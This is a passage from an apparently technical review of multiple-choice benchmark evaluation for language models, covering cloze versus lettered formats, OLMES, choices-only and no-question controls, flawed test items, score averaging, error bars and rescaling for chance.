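| MMLU (5) | 49.5 | not tested | not tested | 62.1 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| MedMCQA (58) | 37.8 | 42.1 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
| ARC Challenge (50) | 58.9 | 64.1 | 66.6 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| OpenBookQA (83) | 63.2 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.0 |

A single demonstration gave most of the gain on MMLU. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, 58 demonstrations raised the cloze score by only 3.4 points and the lettered score by 2.3. This fits the idea that demonstrations mainly show a model what an answer looks like. If they had taught the subject, 58 medical demonstrations should have helped more than one did. OpenBookQA is a partial exception, since its scores rose several more points after the first demonstration.

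There is less evidence about task descriptions. Gu and colleagues left all instructions out of their standard prompts, except for MMLU's original opening line. They based this choice partly on Alzahrani and colleagues' finding that removing the subject from that line hardly changed the ranking of models. A ranking can stay the same while every score falls, so this finding doesn't show that descriptions have no effect on accuracy. The subject is often clear from the question itself, which may be why removing it had so little effect on the ranking. For example, a question about how glucose enters a muscle cell is clearly about biology.

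Gu and colleagues also tested small changes to their own prompts with five models and three question sets. They replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer", changed the punctuation after the letters, added a blank line, and exchanged three of the five demonstrations. No change moved a score by more than 2.8 points. All of these prompts had five demonstrations, so the results don't apply to the zero-shot case, where Mistral's two scores were so far apart.

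### OLMES and the change from cloze to lettered scores

Gu and colleagues created their standard (released in 2024 and published in 2025) because reports were using the same name for different tests. For example, Meta reported that Llama 3 8B scored 78.6% on ARC Challenge using the lettered format, while Hugging Face's leaderboard listed the same model at 60.2% using the cloze format. Both used 25 demonstrations.

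The main rules of OLMES are as follows:

- Begin each question with "Question:" and end the prompt with "Answer:". A few sets that ask for a continuation or a missing word have their own wording.
- Put the same five demonstrations before every question of a set. The researchers chose them by hand and spread the right answers over the letters, so that the examples don't suggest that one letter is usually correct.
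- Use the plain letters A, B, C and so on for the lettered format, and one fixed scoring rule per question set for the cloze format.
- Score every model in both formats and report the higher score.

They chose five demonstrations because earlier work had found little benefit from more, and longer prompts take more compute. The last rule came from their tests of 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of eight of these models.

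| Model | MMLU: cloze | MMLU: lettered | ARC Challenge: cloze | ARC Challenge: lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 37.7 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 26.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 42.1 | 28.0 | 49.7 | 27.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 40.5 | 28.3 | 46.4 | 27.2 |
| StableLM2 1.6B | 37.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.4 | 46.2 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| OLMo 7B, version 0424 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 51.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 66.6 | 57.1 | 79.3 |
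| Llama 3 70B | 60.7 | 79.8 | 69.0 | 93.7 |

Eight of the 15 models scored close to chance on ARC Challenge with lettered options, but all eight scored clearly above chance in the cloze format, which leaves out the options. The strongest models scored much higher with lettered options. Llama 3 70B got 6.3% of the questions wrong in that format and 31% wrong in the cloze format. Cloze scores level off well below 100%, partly because some questions make no sense without the options.

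Larger models are more likely to handle letters, but size is not the only cause. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better with letters than Falcon, with 7 billion. The two versions of OLMo have the same number of parameters, but only the newer one could use letters. Gu and colleagues tested the newer version on the MMLU validation questions as it trained. At first its cloze score rose while its lettered score stayed at chance. After about 400 billion tokens, its lettered score began to rise and soon passed the cloze score, which levelled off.

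The change of format makes it hard to tell how much more knowledge the newer OLMo has. Ai2, which developed both versions, announced the newer one with a headline about a 24-point gain on MMLU. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the lettered score rose by 26.1 points between the versions and the cloze score by 1.9. Much of the announced gain may come from learning to answer with letters. But the cloze format may miss some improvement because of its ceiling, so the gain in knowledge could be anywhere between the two figures.

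The OLMES rule, which reports the higher of a model's two scores, does not solve this problem. The older version gets its cloze score of 40.5% and the newer one its lettered score of 54.4%, so the 13.9-point difference is between results from two different tests. The rule is useful for giving each model a fair chance, but a reader who wants to compare two models needs both scores for each.

On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, all 15 models scored higher with the cloze format than with lettered options, even the models that could use letters well. These datasets ask for a natural continuation or a comparison of two sentences, which is close to the text prediction that base models learn in training. On knowledge questions such as those in MMLU, models score higher with the lettered format once they can use it.

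### The University of Oslo's comparison of test set-ups

OLMES mostly favors the settings that give higher accuracy. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (October 2026), Shenbin Qian and four colleagues at the University of Oslo instead looked for the settings that give a developer the most useful information during training. Their example is a developer who chooses a training dataset by training a small model on each candidate and picking the dataset whose model scores best.

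The researchers used 26 models with 2 billion parameters and the same architecture. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of text in a single language: Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models differed only in the source of this text, which was either web pages in that language or machine translation from English. The researchers scored 11 checkpoints of each model on a total of 80 tasks, some multiple-choice and some requiring written answers. They also tested checkpoints of three larger multilingual models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

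A set-up is a full combination of choices, such as the format, the number of demonstrations, the scoring rule and the way of combining scores from different tasks. The researchers judged every set-up by three criteria:

- **Scores rise with training.** For each model, they computed the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- **Scores stand clear of chance.** They took the gap between the best final score and the chance level, and divided it by the typical variation of a model's score over its last five checkpoints.
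- **Rankings are stable.** They checked how well the order of the models at one checkpoint agreed with the order at the next.

To judge a single choice, they compared pairs of set-ups that differed only in that choice. The win rate of the cloze format, for example, is the share of these comparisons that the cloze set-up won, averaged over the three criteria. A rate of 50% means no advantage. Win rates don't measure the size of the differences.

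| Choice | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| Plain probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| One prompt wording instead of several | 37% | 35% |

For the small models, prompts with five demonstrations did better than prompts with none in 70% of the comparisons. The advantage was greatest on the first criterion, how steadily scores rose during training, where five demonstrations did better in 84%. Every method the researchers tried for choosing a set-up also selected five demonstrations for the larger models, in every language.

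The lettered format did worst on the same criterion. It won only 2% of the comparisons for the 2B models, because a model that can't use letters stays near chance however much it learns. For the larger models, it won 30% of the comparisons on this criterion and 71% of those on stable rankings. The cloze format still had the highest win rate overall, but the hybrid format was the best choice for the larger models in Norwegian, the only language in which the researchers could test it.

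These results agree with those of Gu and colleagues, who measured accuracy and also found that small models need the cloze format. The Oslo evidence on larger models is weaker. It comes from three models trained on 60 to 150 times as much text as the small ones, so the researchers can't separate the effect of size from that of the amount of training. They had the questions in different formats only for Finnish and Norwegian. They describe the changes with scale as suggestive.

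Combining the best option for each setting gave a set-up with cloze questions, five demonstrations, several prompt wordings, the per-character mean and the plain probability of the correct answer. It ranked sixth among the 264 set-ups that the researchers could compare across all four languages, scoring 0.93 against 0.95 for the best. A developer can therefore choose the settings one at a time with little loss in score. But a set-up that works well for small models isn't always good for larger ones. The correlation between small-model and larger-model results was 0.66 in Finnish and only 0.30 in Norwegian.

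### Two set-ups that reverse a ranking

Qian and colleagues show how much the test set-up matters by using two set-ups to rank six Norwegian models that differ only in their training text. Both set-ups used five demonstrations and took the best result from several prompt wordings.

| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Lettered |
| Scoring rule | Raw sum | Per-character mean |
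| Measure | Accuracy | Plain probability of the correct answer |
| Highest-ranked training text | MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages | Machine translations from English |
| Lowest-ranked training text | Machine translations from English | MADLAD-400 |

The set-ups also rescaled and averaged the task scores differently. Kendall's tau between their final rankings of the six models was −0.6, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The set-ups therefore disagreed about which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs. A developer relying on set-up A would have trained the full model on native web pages, while one relying on set-up B would have used translated text.

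Each set-up includes at least one choice that had a low win rate for small models. Set-up A uses accuracy, which won 6% of its comparisons, and set-up B uses the lettered format, which won 20%. So the reversal doesn't show that two good set-ups will usually disagree this much. But evaluators use both choices, and neither set-up would look unusual in a published report.

Set-up B is probably the less trustworthy test of knowledge. The plain probability of the correct letter is the total probability of all the answer letters times the correct letter's share of that total. A small model that can't connect letters with options gives the correct letter a share of about a quarter on average. Its score then depends mainly on the total probability it gives the letters, which has little to do with the question. If this happened with the Norwegian models, set-up B partly ranked them by how well they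 had learned exam layouts.

### Consequences for a test with no description and no demonstrations

The bare-question test uses the cloze format with nothing before the question. For small base models, the results from Oslo and from Gu and colleagues strongly support the cloze format but give less support to leaving out demonstrations. The 70% win rate for demonstrations combines results from all the formats and from tasks with written answers, so the benefit may be smaller for cloze questions alone. But without demonstrations, scores will probably rise less steadily from one checkpoint to the next, so a single score is weak evidence that a model has stopped learning.

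Demonstrations on the same subject can contain facts or terms that help with the next question, so removing them makes it easier to attribute a correct answer to the model's training. MedMCQA suggests that this help is small, since 58 medical examples added only a few points. Without demonstrations, however, the model gets no hint about the length or style of answer that the exam expects.

As models improve, the bare cloze test increasingly understates the differences between them. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 7B by 6.7 points in the cloze format and by 20.4 points in the lettered format. Two strong models with similar cloze scores may therefore differ considerably in what they can answer. The lettered format would show this difference better, but the results for Mistral and for MedQA show that it can be unreliable without demonstrations. An evaluator who wants to avoid demonstrations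 could score the same questions in both formats and treat a large disagreement as a sign that the test may be unreliable.

Qian and colleagues' results also support using several prompt wordings instead of one, at both model sizes. Averaging the scores is safer than taking the best, because the best score is higher than the average even for a model that has learned almost nothing. It was already three points higher at the first checkpoint, after 2% of training, and 5.3 points higher at the last. Much of the apparent distance from chance therefore came from the method of combining the scores.

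Good results on the three criteria don't prove that a set-up measures knowledge. Qian and colleagues say that their recommended set-ups give informative signals but are not necessarily "the most valid measures of model quality". A set-up could meet all three criteria and still measure only a narrow ability or miss differences in the training data that matter later.

The plain probability of the correct answer illustrates the problem, although it had the highest win rate in the study. Its chance level is zero, so any probability counts as above chance. It can also rise before a model can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, so it is useful to a developer checking whether training is still having an effect. A researcher checking whether a model has learned a particular subject also needs to know how probable the wrong options have become.

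## Tests with the question removed

Readers usually compare a multiple-choice score with the chance level and treat anything above chance as knowledge. Evaluators can test that interpretation by removing the question. Suppose the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. A model that prefers Paris because the name is common will be right if the question asks for the capital of France and wrong if it asks for an African capital. If the right answers in a test tend to be the more common names, or the longer or better-written texts, a model can beat chance without connecting any question to its answer.

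A choices-only test shows the model the options and leaves out the question. If the options contain no clues to the answer, the model should score at chance level. The model could have earned any points above that level without knowing the answer to the question.

### Answering from the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave this test to four open models: Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each prompt contained 5 to 25 demonstrations followed by four lettered options, all without the questions, and the model answered with a letter. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common correct letter. Llama 2 had the largest lead, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points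 above the baseline.

The models might have memorised the tests. To check, the researchers kept the question but made the options useless by repeating the right answer beside all four letters, leaving the options blank, or dropping them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do well. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This check would miss a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its letter.

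The remaining explanations were that the models exploited flaws in the options or guessed at the missing question. HellaSwag, with its machine-written wrong endings, had the highest choices-only scores, which points to flaws. To find out whether the models could judge an option on its own, the researchers showed them one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were also comparing the options.

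To test the other explanation, the researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was close to the choices-only score. The researchers also read some of the questions Llama 2 wrote for ARC. In 43 cases, the model wrote a question that the options could answer and then chose the right answer, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. When the model chose a wrong answer, its question never had the same meaning as the original.

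Newer models are more often able to choose the right answer without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 of them, and all scored well above guessing without the questions. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. When a model guessed what the question was and chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Other correct answers came from superficial cues. For a question about heat-producing reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the engine was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

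A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its choice, and the researchers treat it as tentative evidence. But a model needs knowledge of the subject to work out a hidden question and answer it, so a high choices-only score doesn't prove that a test is broken.

### Shortcuts when the question is visible

A model that can choose the right answer from the options alone may not rely on that ability when it also has the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests this with pairs of questions that share two options but have different answers. For example, the options might be "the sun" and "the rain", with one question asking what dries a wet road and the other what fills a pond. A model that ignores the questions gives the same answer to both and gets one right, so it scores 50%.

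Because new questions could have introduced new cues, a program searched 7,611 existing questions from six commonsense sets for pairs in which each question's right answer meant the same as a wrong option in the other. This produced 820 questions. A model that ranked high because of shortcuts should have ranked lower on the paired questions, but the order of the 12 models hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.88 with five demonstrations and 0.91 with ten.

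Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models ranked highly mainly because of shortcuts. Their comparison can detect a model that relies on shortcuts more than the others do, but not reliance that all the models share, because that would raise every score without changing the ranking. The result therefore supports trusting a ranking more than trusting the size of a score, and it covers only commonsense questions.

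### Training a model on the options

Prompting may not reveal every clue in the answer options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items held out from training.

| Test | Chance level | Accuracy from the options alone |
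|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |

GoldenSwag was meant to remove HellaSwag's faults. Models prompted with the options alone score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, including extra wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, which seem to be easier to recognise than the wrong options that people write for exams.

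These numbers measure how much right and wrong options differ, not how much a base model gains from the difference. Qwen3-4B learned the patterns of one test by training on thousands of examples. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A likelihood score of 80% on HellaSwag is suspect, but the 87% doesn't show that the whole score came from shortcuts.

### Asking without the options

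Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the options altogether. Their method, answer matching, has three steps:

1. Give the model the question without the options and let it write an answer.
2. Give a second model the question, the written answer and the answer from the key.
3. Have the second model decide whether the two answers mean the same, and count a match as correct.

The researchers first checked the method on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can verify. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems at the hardest level, and the researchers compared the verdicts from several grading methods with the program's. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

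| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| A much larger model judging the answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Asking about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze likelihood scoring | 0.07 |

The MATH result in the last row is a good reason not to use the cloze format for calculations, because MATH problems need several lines of working and likelihood scoring doesn't let the model write any. It is much weaker evidence against using the format for questions that ask for a fact.

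They then hand-graded four leading models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the 619 questions that two graders considered clear and limited to one answer, recent models judging whether answers matched the key agreed with the human graders about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. The human graders also relied on the key, so this validates the models' matching but not the key.

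The method has drawbacks for knowledge testing. Removing the questions that depend on their options cut the two sets by more than half and left a larger share of science and engineering questions. The method also works poorly for base models, because they often don't write usable answers.

Models score much lower when the answer options are removed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the average accuracy of a group of models on 2,576 medical questions dropped from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 without them. Shortcuts can explain only part of the drop in accuracy, because options also help a model recall facts that it recognises but can't produce unaided, and they show how specific an answer has to be.

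### How common flawed questions are

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to check a question for three kinds of fault: whether it appears on the web, whether its options contain a shortcut, and how many of 19 rules for writing exam questions it breaks. The tool reports a shortcut only if strong models find the right option without seeing the question and also guess the question wrongly. For example, if the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but one that works out that the question must be about recycling has not.

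On TruthfulQA, models chose the right option without seeing the question 83% of the time, but the tool found shortcuts in only 6% of the questions.

The researchers ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 sets. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online and shortcuts in 23% of those from Social IQa, a set about everyday social situations. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two writing rules. In seven of the 12 sets, so did more than 90% of the questions, and educators consider a question with two such errors unacceptable. Sets taken from student exams had far fewer errors, though more of their questions were online. Ten models then answered the questions, with these average accuracies:

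| Fault | MMLU: faulty | MMLU: others | All sets: faulty | All sets: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found online | 85% | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| Shortcut in the options | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Two or more writing errors | 77% | 83% | 75% | 84% |

Questions with shortcuts were, if anything, slightly harder, which fits the finding that models rarely depend on the options when they can read the question. Writing errors were associated with the largest drops in accuracy. Removing the questions with two or more errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth, while removing the same number of questions at random changed the ranking less. Because these comparisons are between different questions, the faulty ones may also be harder for other reasons. The tool that detects these faults also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 71%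 of the questions they checked for online copies and on about 82% of the checks for the other two faults.

### The no-question control for cloze scores

Most of these studies showed the model all the options at once. In the cloze format, the model sees one option at a time, so it can't look for the odd one out or infer the question from the full set. Answers whose text is common anyway still have an advantage, and the equivalent control is to score each answer with no question before it.

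1. Score the test as usual and save the model's choice for each question.
2. Delete the question, keep "Answer:", and compute the log-likelihood of each option again.
3. Apply the same length correction as in step 1, so that both scores have the same length bias.
4. Take the option with the highest result as the no-question choice, and compute the accuracy of these choices.

Step 2 gives the priors that PMI scoring subtracts, so an evaluator who has already computed PMI needs no further runs. The EleutherAI program calculates these priors for its acc_mutual_info measure. Biderman and colleagues list three possible replacements for the question: an empty string, the model's special start token, or a placeholder such as "Answer:".

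The insulin question shows how the control works. These are its invented log-likelihoods, divided by the number of characters.

| Option | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | −0.600 | −1.400 |
| Beta cells of the pancreas | −0.231 | −0.692 |
| The front lobe of the pituitary gland | −0.238 | −0.514 |

Without the question, the model chooses the pituitary gland. With the question, it chooses the beta cells, which is correct, so the point for this answer depends on the question. If the model had chosen the beta cells both times, it would be unclear whether the point depended on the question.

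In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran this control on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They used the per-token mean and no demonstrations. In PIQA, the model has to choose the better of two ways to do a practical task.

| Test | Chance level | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
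| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

Gopher beat chance by far more on PIQA than on Social IQa, but including the question raised its accuracy by only 7.3 points on PIQA, compared with 13.9 on Social IQa. From the smallest model tested, with 44 million parameters, to Gopher, accuracy on PIQA rose by 17.9 points with the question and by 13.0 without it. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from a better sense of which instructions sound plausible.

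Li and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the two scores or using PMI. To interpret the gap, suppose that a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions, and on the rest picks the answer it would have picked without the question. If N is its no-question accuracy and learned answers are no more common among the questions it would guess correctly than among the others, its ordinary accuracy is A = k + (1 − k) × N, so k = (A − N) / (1 − N). Under these crude assumptions, k for Gopher is 51% on HellaSwag and 27% on PIQA. Using the chance level for N would raise these estimates to 72% and 61%.

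In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) compared models' HellaSwag choices item by item, with and without the question, mostly using small models and the per-token mean. Llama 3.2 1B was right both with and without the question on 43% of items, right only with it on 19%, and right only without it on 4%. Across all their models, about 68% of choices stayed the same when the question was removed. Chizhov and colleagues take this as a sign that the question is not decisive in most of HellaSwag.

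The 68% agreement between choices made with and without the question doesn't show that the model ignored the question. A model that always used the question and answered correctly would still have 65% agreement if its choices without the question were right 65% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers is better evidence, and Llama 3.2 1B chose the same wrong answer with and without the question on 26% of the questions.

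The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the question. Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on HellaSwag with the question removed and with the question replaced by a passage of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that printers use as filler. Accuracy was 79.2% with the real question, 64.6% with no question, and 52.3% with the filler. An evaluator who reports only the drop in accuracy should say which replacement produced it.

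A no-question score a little above chance is normal even for a carefully written exam. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how often the ideas named in exam options appear in large text collections. They used two private sets of questions from university courses and one public set of science questions. Right answers appeared more often than wrong ones, and always choosing the most common option scored up to 9.0% above guessing.

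Subtracting the no-question score sometimes removes credit for real knowledge. If the question is "Which statement about genes is correct?", the options are complete sentences, and a model that has learned some genetics should assign the true one a higher probability even without the question. An evaluator can check for this by reading a sample of the items that the model got right both with and without the question.

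Another approach is to delete the questions that a model can answer without seeing them, as researchers have done to make a shortcut-free subset of WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. With cloze scoring, if an evaluator deletes every question that a model got right without seeing it, the model's prior favors a wrong answer on all the remaining questions. The model would then score 0% instead of 25% if it learned nothing from the questions, and could still score below chance if it knew a little. The filtered score is safer for comparing models if the evaluator uses a different model to choose which questions to delete.

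## Averaging scores across subjects

A model scores one or zero on each question in a multiple-choice test, so a test like MMLU produces thousands of scores. Evaluators usually publish only the average, which they compute in one of two ways. The two methods can differ by many points for the same answers.

### The mean over questions and the mean over subjects

The mean over questions, or micro-average, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. For the mean over subjects, or macro-average, an evaluator first computes the accuracy in each subject and then averages those accuracies. If subject s has nₛ questions and accuracy pₛ, and there are S subjects:

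mean over questions = Σ nₛpₛ / Σ nₛ

mean over subjects = Σ pₛ / S

Suppose a test has one subject with 1,500 questions, on which a model scores 40%, and nine subjects with 100 questions each, on which it scores 70%.

- Over questions, the model has 600 + 630 = 1,230 correct answers out of 2,400, which is 51.25%.
- Over subjects, the average is (40 + 9 × 70) / 10 = 67%.

MMLU's subjects differ in size about as much as those in this example. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of test questions in each subject. The table shows the weight of some subjects in each mean.

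| Subject | Questions | Weight in the mean over questions | Weight in the mean over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Virology | 166 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| College chemistry, and nine others of the same size | 100 each | 0.7% each | 1.8% each |

Professional law has more weight in the mean over questions than the ten smallest subjects combined. If two models score 20 points apart in law and the same in every other subject, they differ by 2.2 points in the mean over questions but only 0.4 in the mean over subjects.

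*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), which introduced MMLU, almost certainly reports the mean over questions. It calls its main results "average weighted accuracy" without giving the weights. The largest GPT-3 scored 40.8% in the humanities, 50.4% in the social sciences, 36.7% in STEM and 48.8% in the remaining subjects. Weighting these scores by the number of questions gives 43.8%, and weighting them by the number of subjects gives 43.3%, compared with a published average of 43.9%. In a Hugging Face discussion, a user who had read the original code and was asking which mean the Open LLM Leaderboard reported also described the code's result as a weighted average.

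The EleutherAI program weights subjects by size by default, according to its documentation page *groups and benchmarks*. A copy of its MMLU settings on Hugging Face has this weighting switched on. Other programs use the unweighted mean over subjects, including *evaluate cmmlu*, a script for CMMLU, the Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

Both weightings are partly arbitrary. Students collected the MMLU questions from free sources online, so a subject's size probably depends on how many practice questions they could find. Equal weights depend on how the creators divided fields into subjects. For example, psychology counts as two subjects, and mathematics and statistics together count as five. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* found little difference between averaging over tasks and over categories of tasks for tracking a model's training. A reader comparing two published scores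 mainly needs to know that both use the same mean.

### Losses that an average hides

A model can lose much of its knowledge of a field while its average score barely changes. If its scores fall by 20 points in high school biology, college biology, medical genetics and virology, and stay the same in the other 53 subjects, the mean over subjects falls by 1.4 points. The mean over questions falls by only 1.0 point, because those four subjects have 720 questions, about 5% of the test. Researchers who withhold a domain from training therefore check subsets of subjects, as well as the total score, for side effects.

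An average is also not very informative when a model's scores vary widely. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the largest GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. Stanford CRFM publishes the accuracy for each of the 57 subjects, so readers can look for such differences.

Scores on single subjects are noisy because each is based on a small number of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that GPT-3 learned topics in an unusual order, since it did better in college medicine (47.4%) and college mathematics (35.0%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%). The 5.1-point gap between college and elementary mathematics could easily be luck, because the college subject has only 100 questions, though the lead of college medicine is too large for that.

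### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set of similar questions. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the test had drawn a different sample. For accuracy p on n independent questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 3.9 points for virology, 1.3 for professional law and 0.4 for all MMLU questions pooled. It is slightly larger for the mean over subjects, about 0.5 points, because the small, noisy subjects count as much as the large ones.

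A comparison between two models has two sources of noise. If both score about 50% on the same 100 questions, the difference has a standard error of 7.1 points when an evaluator treats the scores as unrelated. Models tend to find the same questions hard, however, so Miller recommends working with the difference on each question:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

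Here r is the correlation between the two models' results. With r = 0.5, the standard error falls from 7.1 to 5.0 points without any extra testing. Even so, 100 questions per subject are enough to detect only large changes reliably. A difference has to be about 14 points to be detected in 80% of cases with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Detecting a 3-point difference under the same conditions takes about 2,200 questions, more than any MMLU subject has. Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new test, based on an example in which scores are probabilities and so vary less than right-or-wrong marks. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The example's assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

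If two models were equally good in all 57 subjects, testing each subject at a 5% threshold would still flag about three as different. An evaluator who expects a loss in particular subjects should therefore name them before looking at the results.

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent, which is wrong when several of them concern the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. For such groups, Miller adds a term for every pair of questions i and j in the same group, where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average:

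clustered standard error² = standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

If the answers within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they always agree, each group counts as one observation. For example, 100 questions on 20 passages would then carry as much information as 20 questions, and the standard error at a score of 50% would be 11 points instead of 5. Miller computed both versions of the standard error for some of Anthropic's models on three tests.

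| Test | Reason for the groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions on each passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | The same question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE, high school | Several questions on each passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The correction tripled the error bar on DROP and hardly changed it on RACE, so an evaluator can't guess its size in advance. Subjects also need to be treated as groups when a claim is about academic knowledge in general rather than these 57 subjects, because the 57 are then a sample of possible subjects.

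With likelihood scoring, evaluators can reduce the noise by averaging the correct option's share of the probability instead of counting right answers. In an example by Miller, the probability a model assigns to the right answer on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scoring each question only by whether this probability exceeds one half triples the variance. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 2.9 points for the average probability and 5 points for accuracy. The two averages measure different things, though, so the average probability doesn't replace accuracy.

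### Rescaling for chance

A score of 60% means more on a test with four options than on a true-or-false test. Rescaling puts both on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

When scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets 0% and a perfect score stays 100%, a score of 60% becomes 47% on questions with four options and 20% on questions with two. On MMLU, which has four options, the largest GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested people without special training, recruited online, whose 34.5% becomes 13%.

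If every question has four options, rescaling can't change which of two models scores higher, and rescaling before or after averaging gives the same average. Rescaling doesn't make a result more certain, because the standard error also grows by a third, from 5 points to 6.7 for a subject with 100 questions and 50% accuracy.

Some evaluators replace negative results with zero, which discards information and raises averages. One of the rescaling methods in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* does this. A model that always answers D in the lettered format would get 41 of the 100 college chemistry questions right and 18 of the 100 computer security questions, based on Alzahrani and colleagues' counts of the correct letters in each MMLU subject.

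| | College chemistry | Computer security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 18% | 29.5% |
| Rescaled | 21.3% | −9.3% | 6.0% |
| Rescaled, cut off at zero | 21.3% | 0% | 10.7% |

The cut-off keeps subject scores that are above chance by luck but raises those below chance to zero. This inflates the average even for a model that guesses at random. Over many subjects with 100 questions each, such a model would average about 2.3% instead of zero.

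Scores well below chance are often informative. When A was never the right answer, Moore and colleagues measured a score of 0.7% for GPT-2. This becomes −32% when scores are rescaled to put chance at zero, which clearly indicates a cause other than ignorance. Replacing negative scores with zero would make GPT-2 look like any model that guesses. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 21.6% on the social sciences. With about 3,000 questions, that is more than four standard errors below chance, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. A likely cause is a preference for certain letters.

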